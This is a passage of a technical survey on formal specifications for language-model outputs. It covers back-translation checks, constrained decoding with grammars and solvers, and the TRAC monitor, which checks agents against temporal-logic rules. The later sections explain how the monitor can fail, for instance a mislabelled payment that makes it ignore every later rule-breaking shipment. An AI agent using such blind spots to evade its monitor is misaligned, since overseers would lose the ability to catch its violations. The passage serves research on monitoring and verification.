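*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on 164 programming problems. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on only 28%. But to pass, a model also had to prove formally that its specification accepted each correct example. Even with specifications written by experts, Gemini completed all the proofs for only 30% of the problems. The 28% may therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

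Word limits and banned names don't require such proofs. The broadband company could write 20 sample replies, mark each as acceptable or not, and run the specification on all of them instantly. The orange-vans reply would expose the weakness if someone thought to include it.

### Translating the specification back into English

Back-translation can check a specification without sample outputs. The claimcheck tool does this with two models. The first receives the formal specification and any context needed to read it. Without access to the request, it describes in plain English what the specification guarantees. The second receives that description and the request, but not the specification, and checks whether they express the same guarantee. If they differ, it reports the discrepancy.

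Hiding the request from the first model matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" may describe a specification for sorting instead of what the specification actually says. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array, a list of values, but the specification had one wrong index. The first model wrote that the result contained everything except the last element, and the second model pointed out that the request was to remove the first.

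For the broadband company, the description might read, "The reply has at most 100 words and does not contain the words Beacon or Orbita." A second model comparing this with "do not mention competitors" has a good chance of detecting that it still allows the reply to describe competitors without naming them.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal version. In 362 pairs, the formal version was a program specification in the language Dafny. In the rest, it was a mathematical statement in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, which are languages for proofs that a computer can check. The formal version was faithful in 1,854 pairs. In 1,029 of those, the researchers had rewritten the formal version without changing its meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edits.

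The tool flagged 94.5% of the unfaithful specifications in Dafny and 88.4% in Lean. It also wrongly flagged some faithful ones, from about 8% in Dafny to 22% in Rocq. If 200 of 1,000 Dafny specifications were unfaithful, the tool would catch 189 of them and raise 66 false alarms. About 1.5% of the specifications it accepted would be unfaithful, down from 20% before the check.

Amster and colleagues average the share of unfaithful specifications that claimcheck flags and the share of faithful ones that it accepts. On this measure, claimcheck scored 88% to 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both the request and the specification. When that model also received claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and typical mistakes, claimcheck's lead shrank to between 4 and 6 points, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. In Lean, the single model with the list caught more of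 the unfaithful statements than claimcheck did, 95.9% against 88.4%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing errors might prefer the simpler method.

The tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points more of the unfaithful specifications when the first model could not see the request.

The advantage of back-translation also depends on the judge. In a version of the tool that also showed the judge the specification, the gains were large for weaker judges, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well in a single call with the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier test on model-written Lean statements, where back-translation did worse than direct comparison. Measured by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, back-translation scored 0.65 and direct comparison 0.85.

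Most of the unfaithful specifications in claimcheck's benchmark contain errors that the researchers or earlier benchmark builders planted. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of them assert the opposite of the original statement, which is easy to catch. Newcomb and Ochoa's error counts suggest that a model translating a real request is more likely to leave something out, and the detection rates could be lower for omissions.

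### Asking the user

Sometimes a request is ambiguous. For example, "do not mention competitors" doesn't specify whether the assistant may confirm that other providers exist when a customer asks. The company has to decide that, because a model can only guess.

Bayat and colleagues translate the formula back into English and ask the user to approve the translation before their system acts on the formula. Fixed grammatical rules produce the translation, so the wording of the request cannot influence it. The tool nl2spec, which Newcomb and Ochoa describe, shows which phrase of the request became which part of the formula, and the user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. The system ARTEMIS shows the user sequences of events that help distinguish possible meanings, and the user says which ones are acceptable.

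The ARTEMIS approach seems best suited to catching omissions. The company might approve "does not contain the words Beacon or Orbita" without noticing what the requirement leaves out. The gap is hard to miss if the system shows the company the orange-vans reply and has it decide whether the assistant may send it.

A system also needs a way to determine when to ask the user for clarification. It could translate the request several times and ask whenever the resulting formulas are not logically equivalent. Comparing only how the formulas are written would lead to unnecessary questions, because different formulas can mean the same thing. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but also the least consistent in the formulas it wrote, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different forms.

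Dantas and colleagues report that when requirements are new or ambiguous, errors persist even with interactive clarification. Clarifying questions also take the user's time. They make sense for a company instruction that will govern thousands of replies, but for a single short reply, reading the result may be quicker.

### Does an imperfect specification help if a person reviews it?

Defenders of formal checks can reasonably reply that a specification doesn't have to be perfect, because a person can review it, correct it once, and then use it many times. Even the flawed list of rivals would catch every reply that contains one of the two names in its usual spelling, including some that a busy person would overlook. Models can also draft formulas for a reviewer to choose from. When Newcomb and Ochoa allowed five attempts, four of the six models produced at least one correct formula for 93%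 of the requirements.

But somebody has to recognise the correct formula. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that this person would probably need to know some temporal logic, and the faulty override rule shows how plausible a wrong formula can look. Yang and colleagues warn that even experts may miss subtle errors. Back-translations and sample outputs make it easier for non-experts to check a formula, although a reviewer can still approve an incomplete description.

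Reviewing only the replies that fail a check helps correct a specification that is too strong, but not one that is too weak. If the company's staff review this way, they will soon notice the harmless replies about a beacon light and correct the rule, but they will never see the reply about the orange vans, because it passes. A record of passed checks may also make people less likely to look further. Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the replies that pass, and to know which requirements the system left out of the specification.

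## How can decoding be made to satisfy a formal requirement?

One way to enforce a formal specification is to generate a whole output, check it, and start again if it fails, but this wastes a lot of computation when valid outputs are rare. Constrained decoding instead checks which tokens the specification allows before the model generates each one. If the check is exact, every finished output satisfies the specification as written, even if the specification itself contains mistakes.

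### Masking, one token at a time

Suppose the broadband company's assistant must record an engineer's visit as a day and a half-day, such as "Tue pm", so that booking software can read it. The day must be Mon, Tue or Wed. Before every token, the software running the model takes four steps:

1. It works out what state the prefix is in. After "Tue" and a space, the day is complete and the half-day is missing.
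2. It finds the tokens after which a valid output is still reachable.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token as usual.

With some invented probabilities, the third and fourth steps look like this:

| Next token after "Tue " | Model's probability | Valid output reachable? | Probability after masking |
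|---|---|---|---|
| morning | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| pm | 0.24 | yes | 0.60 |
| am | 0.16 | yes | 0.40 |
| all others | 0.10 | no | 0 |

In general, if p(y) is the model's probability for token y and C is the set of tokens that keep a valid output reachable, the new probability is

q(y) = p(y) / (sum of p over all tokens in C) if y is in C, and 0 otherwise.

The end token goes through the same test, so the model cannot stop after "Tue". Once it has written "Tue pm", the end token is the only one that passes.

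The booking will be correctly formatted but may well be for the wrong time of day. The model gave "morning" and "am" a combined probability of 0.66, against 0.24 for "pm". Masking deletes the probability of "morning" instead of moving it to "am", so "pm" becomes the more likely choice.

The second step is hard because a model's tokens don't match the units of a formal language. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, give the example of a single token containing an opening bracket and an opening brace, which belong to different parts of a program. Their software keeps only the part of such a token that fits the current rule. The model then chooses again, and the new token must begin with the part already kept and continue in a way the next rule allows. The software also saves time by testing tokens only as the model proposes them,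 since most proposals are valid.

Nagy and colleagues call a prefix checker sound if every prefix it accepts has a valid completion, and complete if it accepts every prefix that has one. An unsound checker can let the model reach a point where no valid output is possible, while an incomplete one blocks some valid outputs. According to *Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026), most existing tools are incomplete for real programming languages, partly because of rules like Python's indentation, whose meaning depends on earlier lines. Bouayad's decoder is sound and complete for any language with a grammar in Tree-sitter, a widely used toolkit for analysing code.

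### What regular expressions and grammars can express

A regular expression describes a set of texts using fixed characters, alternatives and repetition. The booking format is (Mon|Tue|Wed) (am|pm), where the vertical bar means "or". Software can check whether a text matches the format with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each character. A fixed number of states is enough to count up to 60 words, but not to match opening and closing brackets that can nest to any depth.

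A context-free grammar can describe nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, a list may consist of an opening bracket, some items and a closing bracket, and each item may be another list. To check the nesting, the software uses a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the most recent entry. It adds an entry for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket.

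A stack can't check every requirement either. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) uses the standard example of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. Software can add an entry to the stack for each a and remove one for each b, but the stack is then empty, so software can't use it to check the number of c's.

| Requirement | Regular expression | Context-free grammar |
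|---|---|---|
| At most 60 words and exactly three bullets | yes | yes |
| Brackets that match at any depth | no | yes |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | no | no |
| Every variable declared before its use | no | no |

The method in the first row also solves the earlier problem of the bus summary that used up all 60 words in two bullets. A single automaton for both rules would detect the clash immediately, because it tracks the two counts together. However, it would be larger, because 61 possible word counts and 4 possible bullet counts make 244 combinations. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), which applies constrained decoding to robot plans, describes this multiplication as a bottleneck when a task combines several rules.

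Language models have much more trouble with the last two rows of the table than with ordinary syntax. Albinhassan and colleagues tested an unconstrained Llama 3.1 70B on three tasks like the one with a's, b's and c's, and found that 99% of its outputs followed the context-free part of the rules but only 39% followed the full rules.

### Choosing a laptop with a solver

Many practical requirements concern relationships between values. Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, enforce them by combining masking with a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic rules. Their example is a laptop with five settings:

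- processor: i5, i7 or i9
- memory: 8, 16 or 32 GB
- graphics: integrated or dedicated
- hard disk: 256, 512 or 1024 GB
- battery: standard or extended

Dedicated graphics require the extended battery. An i7 or i9 requires at least 16 GB of memory, and 16 GB or more requires the extended battery. Of the 108 possible combinations, 45 satisfy all three rules. A grammar could list those 45, but listing every valid combination is infeasible for the larger problems in the study, which have up to 3,189 variables.

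Before the model fills in a setting, the solver computes its feasible domain, the set of values that still appear in at least one valid solution. For a specification F and a variable x,

feasible domain of x = {v : some complete assignment satisfies F and has x = v}.

For instance, if x and y are whole numbers with x + y < 4, 0 < x < 5 and 0 < y < 3, the feasible domain of x is {1, 2}. The value 3 satisfies 0 < x < 5, but then y would have to be below 1, which 0 < y < 3 doesn't allow.

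The software turns the feasible domain into a small grammar, and ordinary masking restricts the model to it. After each choice, the software adds that choice to the specification and the solver computes the next domain. Asked for a gaming laptop, the model produces this sequence:

| Setting | Feasible values | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | i5, i7, i9 | i7 |
| Memory | 16, 32 | 16 |
| Graphics | integrated, dedicated | dedicated |
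| Hard disk | 256, 512, 1024 | 1024 |
| Battery | extended | extended |

Choosing the i7 rules out 8 GB of memory, and both remaining memory sizes rule out the standard battery. That leaves only one possible battery, so the software fills it in without calling the model.

Every output satisfies the specification, provided that the specification has a solution and the solver finishes each calculation. Each value the model picks is feasible, meaning that at least one valid solution contains it and all the earlier choices. When the last variable has a value, the only assignment left is the output itself, so it must be valid. The solver also never removes a value that belongs to a valid solution, although the model may give some of those values no probability.

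Previti and colleagues tested the method on 89 problems, including product configuration, scheduling and routing, with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They compared it with a trial-and-error version in which the model proposes values until the solver confirms that one is feasible. Computing the feasible values first was faster on most problems and needed far fewer model calls. It ran out of time on one problem, while trial and error ran out of time on three and also failed on four problems involving real numbers. In the median problem, 51% of the variables had only one feasible value left by the time the software reached them.

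The solver took a median of 1.1% of the running time. Its share would probably be higher more generally, because the researchers selected problems on which the solver could repeatedly compute feasible values within their budget. Writing the rules into the prompt of the trial-and-error version didn't consistently reduce the number of calls.

### Undoing a choice that is valid but unsuitable

A valid laptop may not be the one the user asked for. Suppose the prompt requests a standard battery and says nothing about the processor. If the model starts with an i7, it has to choose the extended battery four steps later. The specification permits this laptop, so the method described so far would return it.

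Previti and colleagues' backtracking version queries the model before each choice to check whether any feasible value suits the prompt. In this case, the model should reject "extended". The software then adds "the battery is not extended" to the specification and undoes earlier choices, starting with the latest, until a valid solution exists again. Here it has to go back as far as the i7. The new rule allows only an i5, 8 GB and integrated graphics, but leaves the choice of hard disk open.

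Rejected values stay excluded for the rest of the run, even if the model rejected them only because of an earlier choice that the software has since undone. This keeps the search short, but one mistaken rejection can rule out a good solution. If the exclusions leave no solution, the software reports that the prompt conflicts with the specification.

The researchers tested this version on 35 of the smaller problems. When they wrote prompts that no valid solution could satisfy, it correctly reported a conflict for 33 of the 35. They also collected 98 combinations of problem and prompt in which both versions had met a conflict during generation. The judge model, gpt-oss-120b, found that 92 of the 98 outputs went against the prompt without backtracking, and 13 did with backtracking. GPT-5.5, a judge that had played no part in generating the outputs, counted 90 and 14. Because the sample includes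 only cases with a conflict, these numbers show how well backtracking repairs conflicts, but not how often conflicts occur.

### From settings to whole programs

The laptop has a fixed list of settings, but a program can contain any number of statements, and its rules depend on how those statements fit together. Three systems extend solver-style checks to programs. ChopChop (Nagy and colleagues) examines the set of all programs that could complete a prefix. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) translates an unfinished program into a logic problem and passes it to a solver. SEM-CTRL (Albinhassan and colleagues) adds a search for outputs that also solve the task.

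| System | How people write the requirement | What the method guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChopChop | a grammar, plus functions that remove unacceptable programs from a set | any output it returns passes the final check, but it may return none | about 50 to 560 milliseconds per token |
| AGDecode | a grammar whose rules also compute facts about the program | exact enforcement if the solver answers every query | typically 1 to 2 seconds to approve a prefix; about a quarter of queries hit a 5-second limit |
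| SEM-CTRL | a grammar with logical rules and background facts | every finished output obeys the rules | in the worst case, checking time grows exponentially |

The earlier request for a sum of odd integers whose total is even shows how ChopChop works. After "1+2", infinitely many sums are possible, but a short definition covers them all, because a sum is either an integer or a shorter sum plus an integer. One function removes every sum that contains an even integer, and another removes every sum with an odd total. ChopChop then checks whether any sums remain. Some do, such as 1+221, so it accepts the prefix.

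In the first test of ChopChop, three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters had to rewrite ten small programs without changing what the programs compute, at five temperature settings. When the prompt did not include an instruction to mark where the code began and ended, the models succeeded in 0 of 150 runs on their own, 0 of 150 with a grammar alone, and 118 of 150 with ChopChop. One of the grammar-only failures began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". The grammar accepted this English because, in the test's small language, a row of words is a valid series of function calls.

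The second test used 72 tasks in TypeScript, a language that attaches a type, such as number or text, to each value. CodeLlama-13B produced code that compiled in 259 of 360 runs on its own and in 319 with ChopChop. With an earlier tool built specifically for TypeScript, the code compiled in 347 runs, partly because that tool supports more of the language. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The checks added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the 81 that this model normally needs, more than doubling its generation time.

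ChopChop's type checker is complete but not sound, so it never blocks a well-typed program but may accept a prefix that has no valid completion. Nagy and colleagues note that no checker for this problem can be both sound and complete.

AGDecode targets errors that depend on a program's values, such as dividing by zero or using a pointer (a reference to a memory location) that points nowhere. Its rules pass facts up and down the program's structure. The rule for division, for example, requires that the divisor cannot be zero on any path that leads to the division. AGDecode treats the unwritten parts of the program as blanks, and the solver determines whether they can be filled so that all the rules hold.

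In one C test program, the model first wrote a line that stops the program if the pointer "arr" is null, and later wrote "arr[" to read from it. When Maghera and colleagues deleted the earlier line, AGDecode blocked the bracket. Apart from such examples, they measured speed on 77 C tasks but did not report how many finished programs were safe.

The solver's time limit weakens the guarantee. When a query times out, the system can reject the token, which is safe but may block a good program, or accept it and rely on a later query to settle the matter. The experiments accepted the token, with no way to go back if the later query failed. Most timeouts occurred partway through an expression. After "arr[i", for instance, the "i" might be a whole variable name, the start of a longer one or the start of a calculation. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement,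 where fewer possibilities remain.

SEM-CTRL addresses the problem that an output can obey every rule and still be useless. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks, a plan that picks up and puts down the same block forever breaks no rule. At each step, SEM-CTRL uses its rules to find the valid next tokens, which numbered between 1 and 15 in the experiments. It then tries many continuations, scores each by how close it comes to the goal, and spends more effort on the promising ones.

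An experiment on 50 Blocksworld problems separated the contributions of the rules and the search:

| Method | Llama 1B, solved | Llama 70B, solved |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 30% |
| Grammar only | 0% | 30% |
| Full rules, no search | 6% | 40% |
| Full rules and search | 76% | 98% |

With the full rules, every plan was valid, but most still failed to solve the problem until Albinhassan and colleagues added the search. The 70B model with SEM-CTRL solved 96.8% of the full set of 600 problems, close to the 98.5% solved by OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. It also generated fewer tokens per problem, an average of 589 against o4-mini's 1,545, though the token count excludes the time spent checking rules. The comparison also favours SEM-CTRL because it received a formal statement of the puzzle's rules and a planning program's estimate of the distance to the goal.

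### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking removes the tokens that make a valid output impossible, but it treats all the others alike, whether valid completions are common or extremely rare. Suppose a model gives a first token A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. If the model continues freely, the output turns out valid 1% of the time after A and always after B. Masking removes neither, so A keeps its 0.9. But among the valid outputs that the model would produce on its own, the share that start with A is

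(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 0.083.

Masking therefore selects A about eleven times too often. The model then has to continue along a path it would almost never have taken.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string that starts with 1. The outputs all satisfied the grammar, but only 30% ended in 1. The model chose 0 as the first digit about as often as 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000.

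The correct probabilities come from multiplying each token's probability by the chance that a free continuation after it would be valid:

correct probability of y ∝ p(y) × c(prefix + y).

Park and colleagues call c expected future grammaticality. Ordinary masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever a valid completion exists, however unlikely. Computing c exactly is impractical because it depends on the model's behaviour over every possible continuation.

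One exact alternative is to let the model generate freely and discard invalid outputs. This takes about nine attempts on average in the A and B example, but it could take millions for a strict grammar and a long output.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns c by generating repeatedly for the same prompt. It starts like ordinary masking, with c equal to 1 for every prefix that has a valid completion. After each output, it works backwards along the tokens and replaces each estimate with the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the test with binary strings, generating 00000 once is enough to bring the estimate for the prefix 0 close to zero, because almost none of the probability after that 0 leads to a valid string. The next output will then almost certainly start with 1.

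The estimates never fall below the true values and approach them as the number of outputs grows. On tasks in code generation and sentence analysis, ASAp often produced outputs that had a higher probability under the model than those from ordinary masking. But the first output is no better than with masking, so the method offers little to someone who needs a single answer quickly.

Later methods estimate c without repeated generation. Ctrl-G, which *Meta-Ctrl* builds on, trains a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. Ctrl-G can calculate the chance of a valid completion under the simpler model, and it uses that chance in place of c. A poor imitation would distort the probabilities but could not let an invalid output through, because a prefix with no valid completion has a chance of zero under any model. *Meta-Ctrl* handles the syntax of a robot plan separately from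 the rules about its actions, which avoids multiplying the two automata together.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to requirements that only a second model can check, such as tone. For each possible next token, the method simulates how the text might continue and estimates the chance that the second model would accept the result. It then raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. This can steer the bus summary towards formality without a list of forbidden words, although the estimates are approximate and the second model may be wrong.

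None of these methods would fix the booking example. They aim to preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, and the model gives "pm" 0.24 and "am" 0.16. Most of the probability it gave to a morning visit was on a word that the format forbids. A better remedy is to state the format in the prompt, so that the model puts that probability on "am" instead.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

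*Projectional Decoding* (Chen, Hernández López and Babikian, 2026) compared accuracy with and without constraints on the same task. Three versions of the open model Qwen3 had to turn questions about a scene into small programs, and a program counted as correct if running it gave the right result. One set of runs enforced only the grammar. Another also enforced rules about meaning, such as giving each operation the right type of input.

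| Model | No constraint | Grammar only | Grammar and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38% | 37% | 37% |

Constraints helped the smallest model greatly because only 9% of its unconstrained programs had valid syntax. The larger models already wrote valid syntax more than 80% of the time, and constraints barely changed their accuracy. For the 14B model, constraints raised the share of programs that obeyed the semantic rules from 55% to 73% but did not improve accuracy, so the additional valid programs mostly gave wrong answers.

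The loss was larger in ChopChop's TypeScript tests, where DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B produced code that compiled in 214 of 360 runs without constraints but in only 126 with a grammar. Nagy and colleagues attribute the drop to their grammar, which covers only part of TypeScript and so blocks programs that would have compiled. If they are right, the specification is too strong, and a fuller grammar would remove most of the loss.

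Dead ends are harder to dismiss. In one of the TypeScript outputs, a model declared a value as constant and tried to change it several lines later. A checker can block the change, but the mistake is in the declaration. Nagy and colleagues report that models rarely recover from such conflicts and instead fill the remaining space with blank lines, comments or pointless arithmetic. Maghera and colleagues found that a model writing C was almost always stuck once it had written an asterisk to read from an unchecked pointer, because the check needed to come before the asterisk. Chen and colleagues suspect that dead ends also explain why 20% to 27% of their fully constrained programs still broke a rule.

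Backtracking is the natural response, and Previti and colleagues' results suggest it works well when the output is a list of settings. In a long program, it is harder to tell which earlier token to change.

Another point in favor of masking is that it seldom has to override the model. In the TypeScript tests with ChopChop, 96.4% of the tokens in the output were the model's first proposal. But the experiment with binary strings shows that a single early choice can spoil an output, so the share of tokens affected is a poor measure of the damage.

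A more useful number is how much probability the mask removes at each step. In the booking example it removed 0.60, a sign that the model favored text the format didn't allow. Previti and colleagues think that, in principle, this kind of gap between the constrained and unconstrained probabilities is the right signal for when to backtrack, but in practice they used the simpler question about suitable values. Software that applies a mask to the full set of probabilities can record this number with almost no extra computation and use it to flag outputs that are valid but may differ in meaning from what the model would have written without the mask.

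## How are rules about order and timing checked as output develops?

Masking can keep a single output within a format, but many of an agent's requirements concern the order of its actions across a run. A shop may let its agent take payments and ship goods, but forbid it to ship before the customer pays. Neither action breaks this rule by itself, so a monitor must track what has already happened. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such rules, and Dantas and colleagues describe temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents.

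### Next, until, eventually and always

LTL treats a run as a sequence of steps. At each step, some basic facts are true, such as "paid" or "ship", and the rest are false. The symbol ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Four operators connect a step to later ones:

| Operator | Symbol | Letter | True if |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | ○p | X | p is true at the next step |
| until | p U q | U | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
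| eventually | ◇p | F | p is true now or at some later step |
| always | □p | G | p is true now and at every later step |

Only the operators "next" and "until" (U) are basic. "Eventually p" (◇p) is short for "true U p", and "always p" is short for ¬◇¬p, meaning that p never fails.

"No shipping until payment" becomes ¬ship U paid. This is slightly stricter than the English, because LTL's "until" also requires the payment to arrive at some point. If a customer cancels the order before paying, the rule is never met, even though nothing ships. A variant called "weak until" removes that requirement.

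"Every invoice is eventually paid" becomes □(invoice → ◇paid).

### Rewriting the rule after each step

A monitor can check these formulas by progression. After each step, it replaces the rule with whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy. For "until", the replacement is

progress(p U q) = progress(q) or (progress(p) and (p U q)).

If q is true now, the rule is met. Otherwise p must be true now, and the whole rule carries over to the next step. Suppose the shop's agent receives an invoice and then ships the goods:

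| Step | True facts | Calculation | Remaining rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice | false or (true and rule) | ¬ship U paid | undecided |
| 2 | ship | false or (false and rule) | false | broken |

At step 1, nobody has paid and nothing has shipped, so the rule carries over unchanged. At step 2, both halves of the calculation are false, so no continuation can satisfy the rule. If a payment had arrived at step 2 instead, the remaining rule would have been "true" and the verdict "met".

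The invoice rule behaves differently. After an unpaid invoice, the remaining rule is

◇paid and □(invoice → ◇paid).

No finite prefix can violate this rule, because the payment may still come later, and no finite prefix can establish that the rule has been met, because another invoice may arrive. A verdict requires either treating the end of the run as the deadline or writing a deadline into the rule. "Pay within two steps" would be □(invoice → (paid or ○paid or ○○paid)), where ○ means "next step". Each step without a payment shortens the remaining requirement by one step, until it becomes false.

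Plain LTL also can't distinguish one invoice from another. Two unpaid invoices leave the requirement "◇paid and ◇paid", which is the same as ◇paid, so a single payment would clear both. Requiring a separate payment for each invoice takes a first-order version of the logic, which has variables for individual invoices. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that temporal logic can express "an alarm fires within k steps", but that a limit on the false-alarm rate over a rolling window needs arithmetic that the logic's basic true-or-false form lacks.

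### TRAC: a model labels the facts, and logic checks the order

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, apply progression to language models in an algorithm called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). It uses only the model's inputs and outputs. At each step, TRAC does the following:

1. It records the latest input and the model's output, which may be an action or a sentence.
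2. A labelling function reads the history and returns the facts that are true. This can be ordinary code, a trained classifier or another language model.
3. Progression rewrites the rule using those facts.
4. If the rule has changed, TRAC saves the step, its labels and the new rule as evidence.
5. It reports "violated" if the remaining rule is false, "satisfied" if it is true, and undecided otherwise.

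In the shop example, the evidence would consist of step 2 alone, since step 1 left the rule as it was.

Monitors more often turn the formula into a finite automaton before the run starts, as Brunello, Geatti and colleagues describe in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because people can read the remaining rule, the system can quote it in a prompt, and users can add or remove rules without building a new automaton.

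TRAC's soundness theorem covers both final verdicts. If the labelling function is perfect, no continuation can satisfy a rule that TRAC reports as "violated" or break one that it reports as "satisfied". This follows because each time TRAC rewrites a rule, a run satisfies the old rule exactly when the rest of the run satisfies the new one.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that TRAC reaches a verdict as early as possible. For example, no run can satisfy both "the parcel eventually ships" and "the parcel never ships", but progression leaves them unchanged and undecided until a parcel ships. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such cases rarely occur in real specifications.

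Since a broken rule stays broken, basic TRAC reports only the first violation. A variant can detect several because it restores the original rule after every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. Its verdicts therefore depend on exactly what each label means. If "paid" is true only at the moment of payment, the payment satisfies the shipping rule, the rule starts again, and a proper shipment one step later violates it. For this rule, the label should stay true once the customer has paid. A label that stays true would be wrong for the invoice rule, because one old payment would cover every later invoice.

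### Are language models good judges of order?

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that read the whole log and looked for violations themselves. Several models acted as agents in three simulated environments, and the researchers then audited the logs:

| Environment | Agent's task | Rules | Example of a rule | Accuracy of model labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | deliver 20 packages | 27 | deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
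| TextWorld | cook a meal | 4 | use the knife within four steps of taking it | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | measure a temperature | 5 | measure substance B before boxing it | 98–99% |

One group of judges received only the log and the rules in English. A second group also received one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and a third received those examples plus a perfect list of the facts that were true at every step. TRAC used the resetting variant, with a language model as the labelling function. The score was F1, averaged over 40 runs.

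TRAC scored highest throughout. Even with a small model as the labeller, it did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges perfect facts didn't reliably help them, which suggests that reasoning about order was harder for them than recognising events.

The comparison favours TRAC in some ways. The ground truth came from TRAC itself, running with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. If a formula misstated its English rule, TRAC's resulting verdict would still count as correct, and a judge that interpreted the English properly could be marked wrong. Such mistakes were probably rare, because people wrote the formulas for two of the environments, and software compiled the truck rules from an existing formal language. But the results therefore leave out the errors that models make when they translate requests into LTL. The judges also had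 to assess every action in a log in one response, while the labeller answered narrow questions about individual steps.

A second set of tests avoids the problem with the ground truth. The researchers generated random events, such as a red oval appearing beside a deer, and asked models whether a complete sequence satisfied a rule. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule was ◇(A and ○◇B), which means that A happens at some point and B happens later. The complex rule branched into 16 possible chains of events.

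As the gap between A and B grew from 1 to 1,000 steps, smaller models began to fail on the simple rule at a gap of about 10 and dropped to near chance. The strongest models handled the simple rule well but declined on the complex one. Raising the number of rules from 1 to 20 had a similar effect, as did describing more objects at each step. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding its LTL formula, didn't reliably help. The sequences had to grow along with the gap, though, so the gap test can't separate the effect of the gap from that of sequence length.

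Progression doesn't have this difficulty, because once A has happened, the remaining rule is ◇B, whether B comes one step later or a thousand. With correct labels, TRAC makes no mistakes on these sequences, so Alamdari and colleagues didn't run it on them.

The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no tools and are no longer the strongest available. A current model could write a short program to check the log, which the researchers leave to future work. This would probably remove much of the judges' disadvantage, but only because exact software would then check the order, as it does in TRAC.

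### Forecasting a violation three steps ahead

An undecided rule may be close to breaking or nowhere near it. To tell the difference, an extended version of TRAC has the model generate several possible continuations, each three steps long, and checks them all:

estimated risk = continuations that break a rule / continuations generated.

If the agent ships the goods before payment in 4 of 10 sampled continuations, the estimated risk is 0.4. When the risk reaches a chosen threshold, the system intervenes before the agent acts. The sampled steps contain no new input from the environment, so the forecast can't account for unexpected events such as a customer cancelling.

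Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions:

| Intervention | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Resample | generates five possible outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations |
| Inject | adds the remaining rule to the prompt in English and tells the model to double-check |
| Switch | takes the next action from a copy of the model that has only the rules, without the task |

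They ran each method 40 times in each environment, on smaller tasks than in the audit, such as delivering 5 packages instead of 20. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, though the size of the reduction varied. Task performance, measured by packages delivered or progress on the recipe or experiment, didn't fall significantly.

"At least one of three" is a lenient standard because the best of three methods will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. A company would also have to choose its method in advance. The researchers deliberately picked models that were capable enough for the tasks but still broke rules fairly often, so a stronger agent would have less room to improve.

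### When the labels are wrong

The soundness theorem assumes perfect labels, which no language model provides. If a labeller is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it labels 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At the 78% accuracy typical of IPC-Trucks, the probability of getting ten labels in a row right is about 8%.

TRAC still beat the judges in that environment, so most wrong labels can't have led to wrong verdicts. A rule usually depends on a few facts at a few moments. But some errors do lasting damage. In the shipping rule, if a real payment goes unlabeled, TRAC raises a false alarm when the goods ship. Labeling a payment that never happened is worse, because basic TRAC then treats the rule as met and ignores every later shipment.

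*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, by Schwenger, Mascle and colleagues, gives a similar example from driving. The rule is that if the camera's view is always clear, the car must always stay in its lane. One glitchy frame makes the "if" part false, so the car satisfies the rule however it drives.

A larger labeller may not help. On IPC-Trucks, Qwen-7B's accuracy was 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 78%, probably because some facts, such as whether part of a truck is free, depend on earlier actions and aren't visible in the current one. Ordinary code that tracks the truck's contents would label those facts better.

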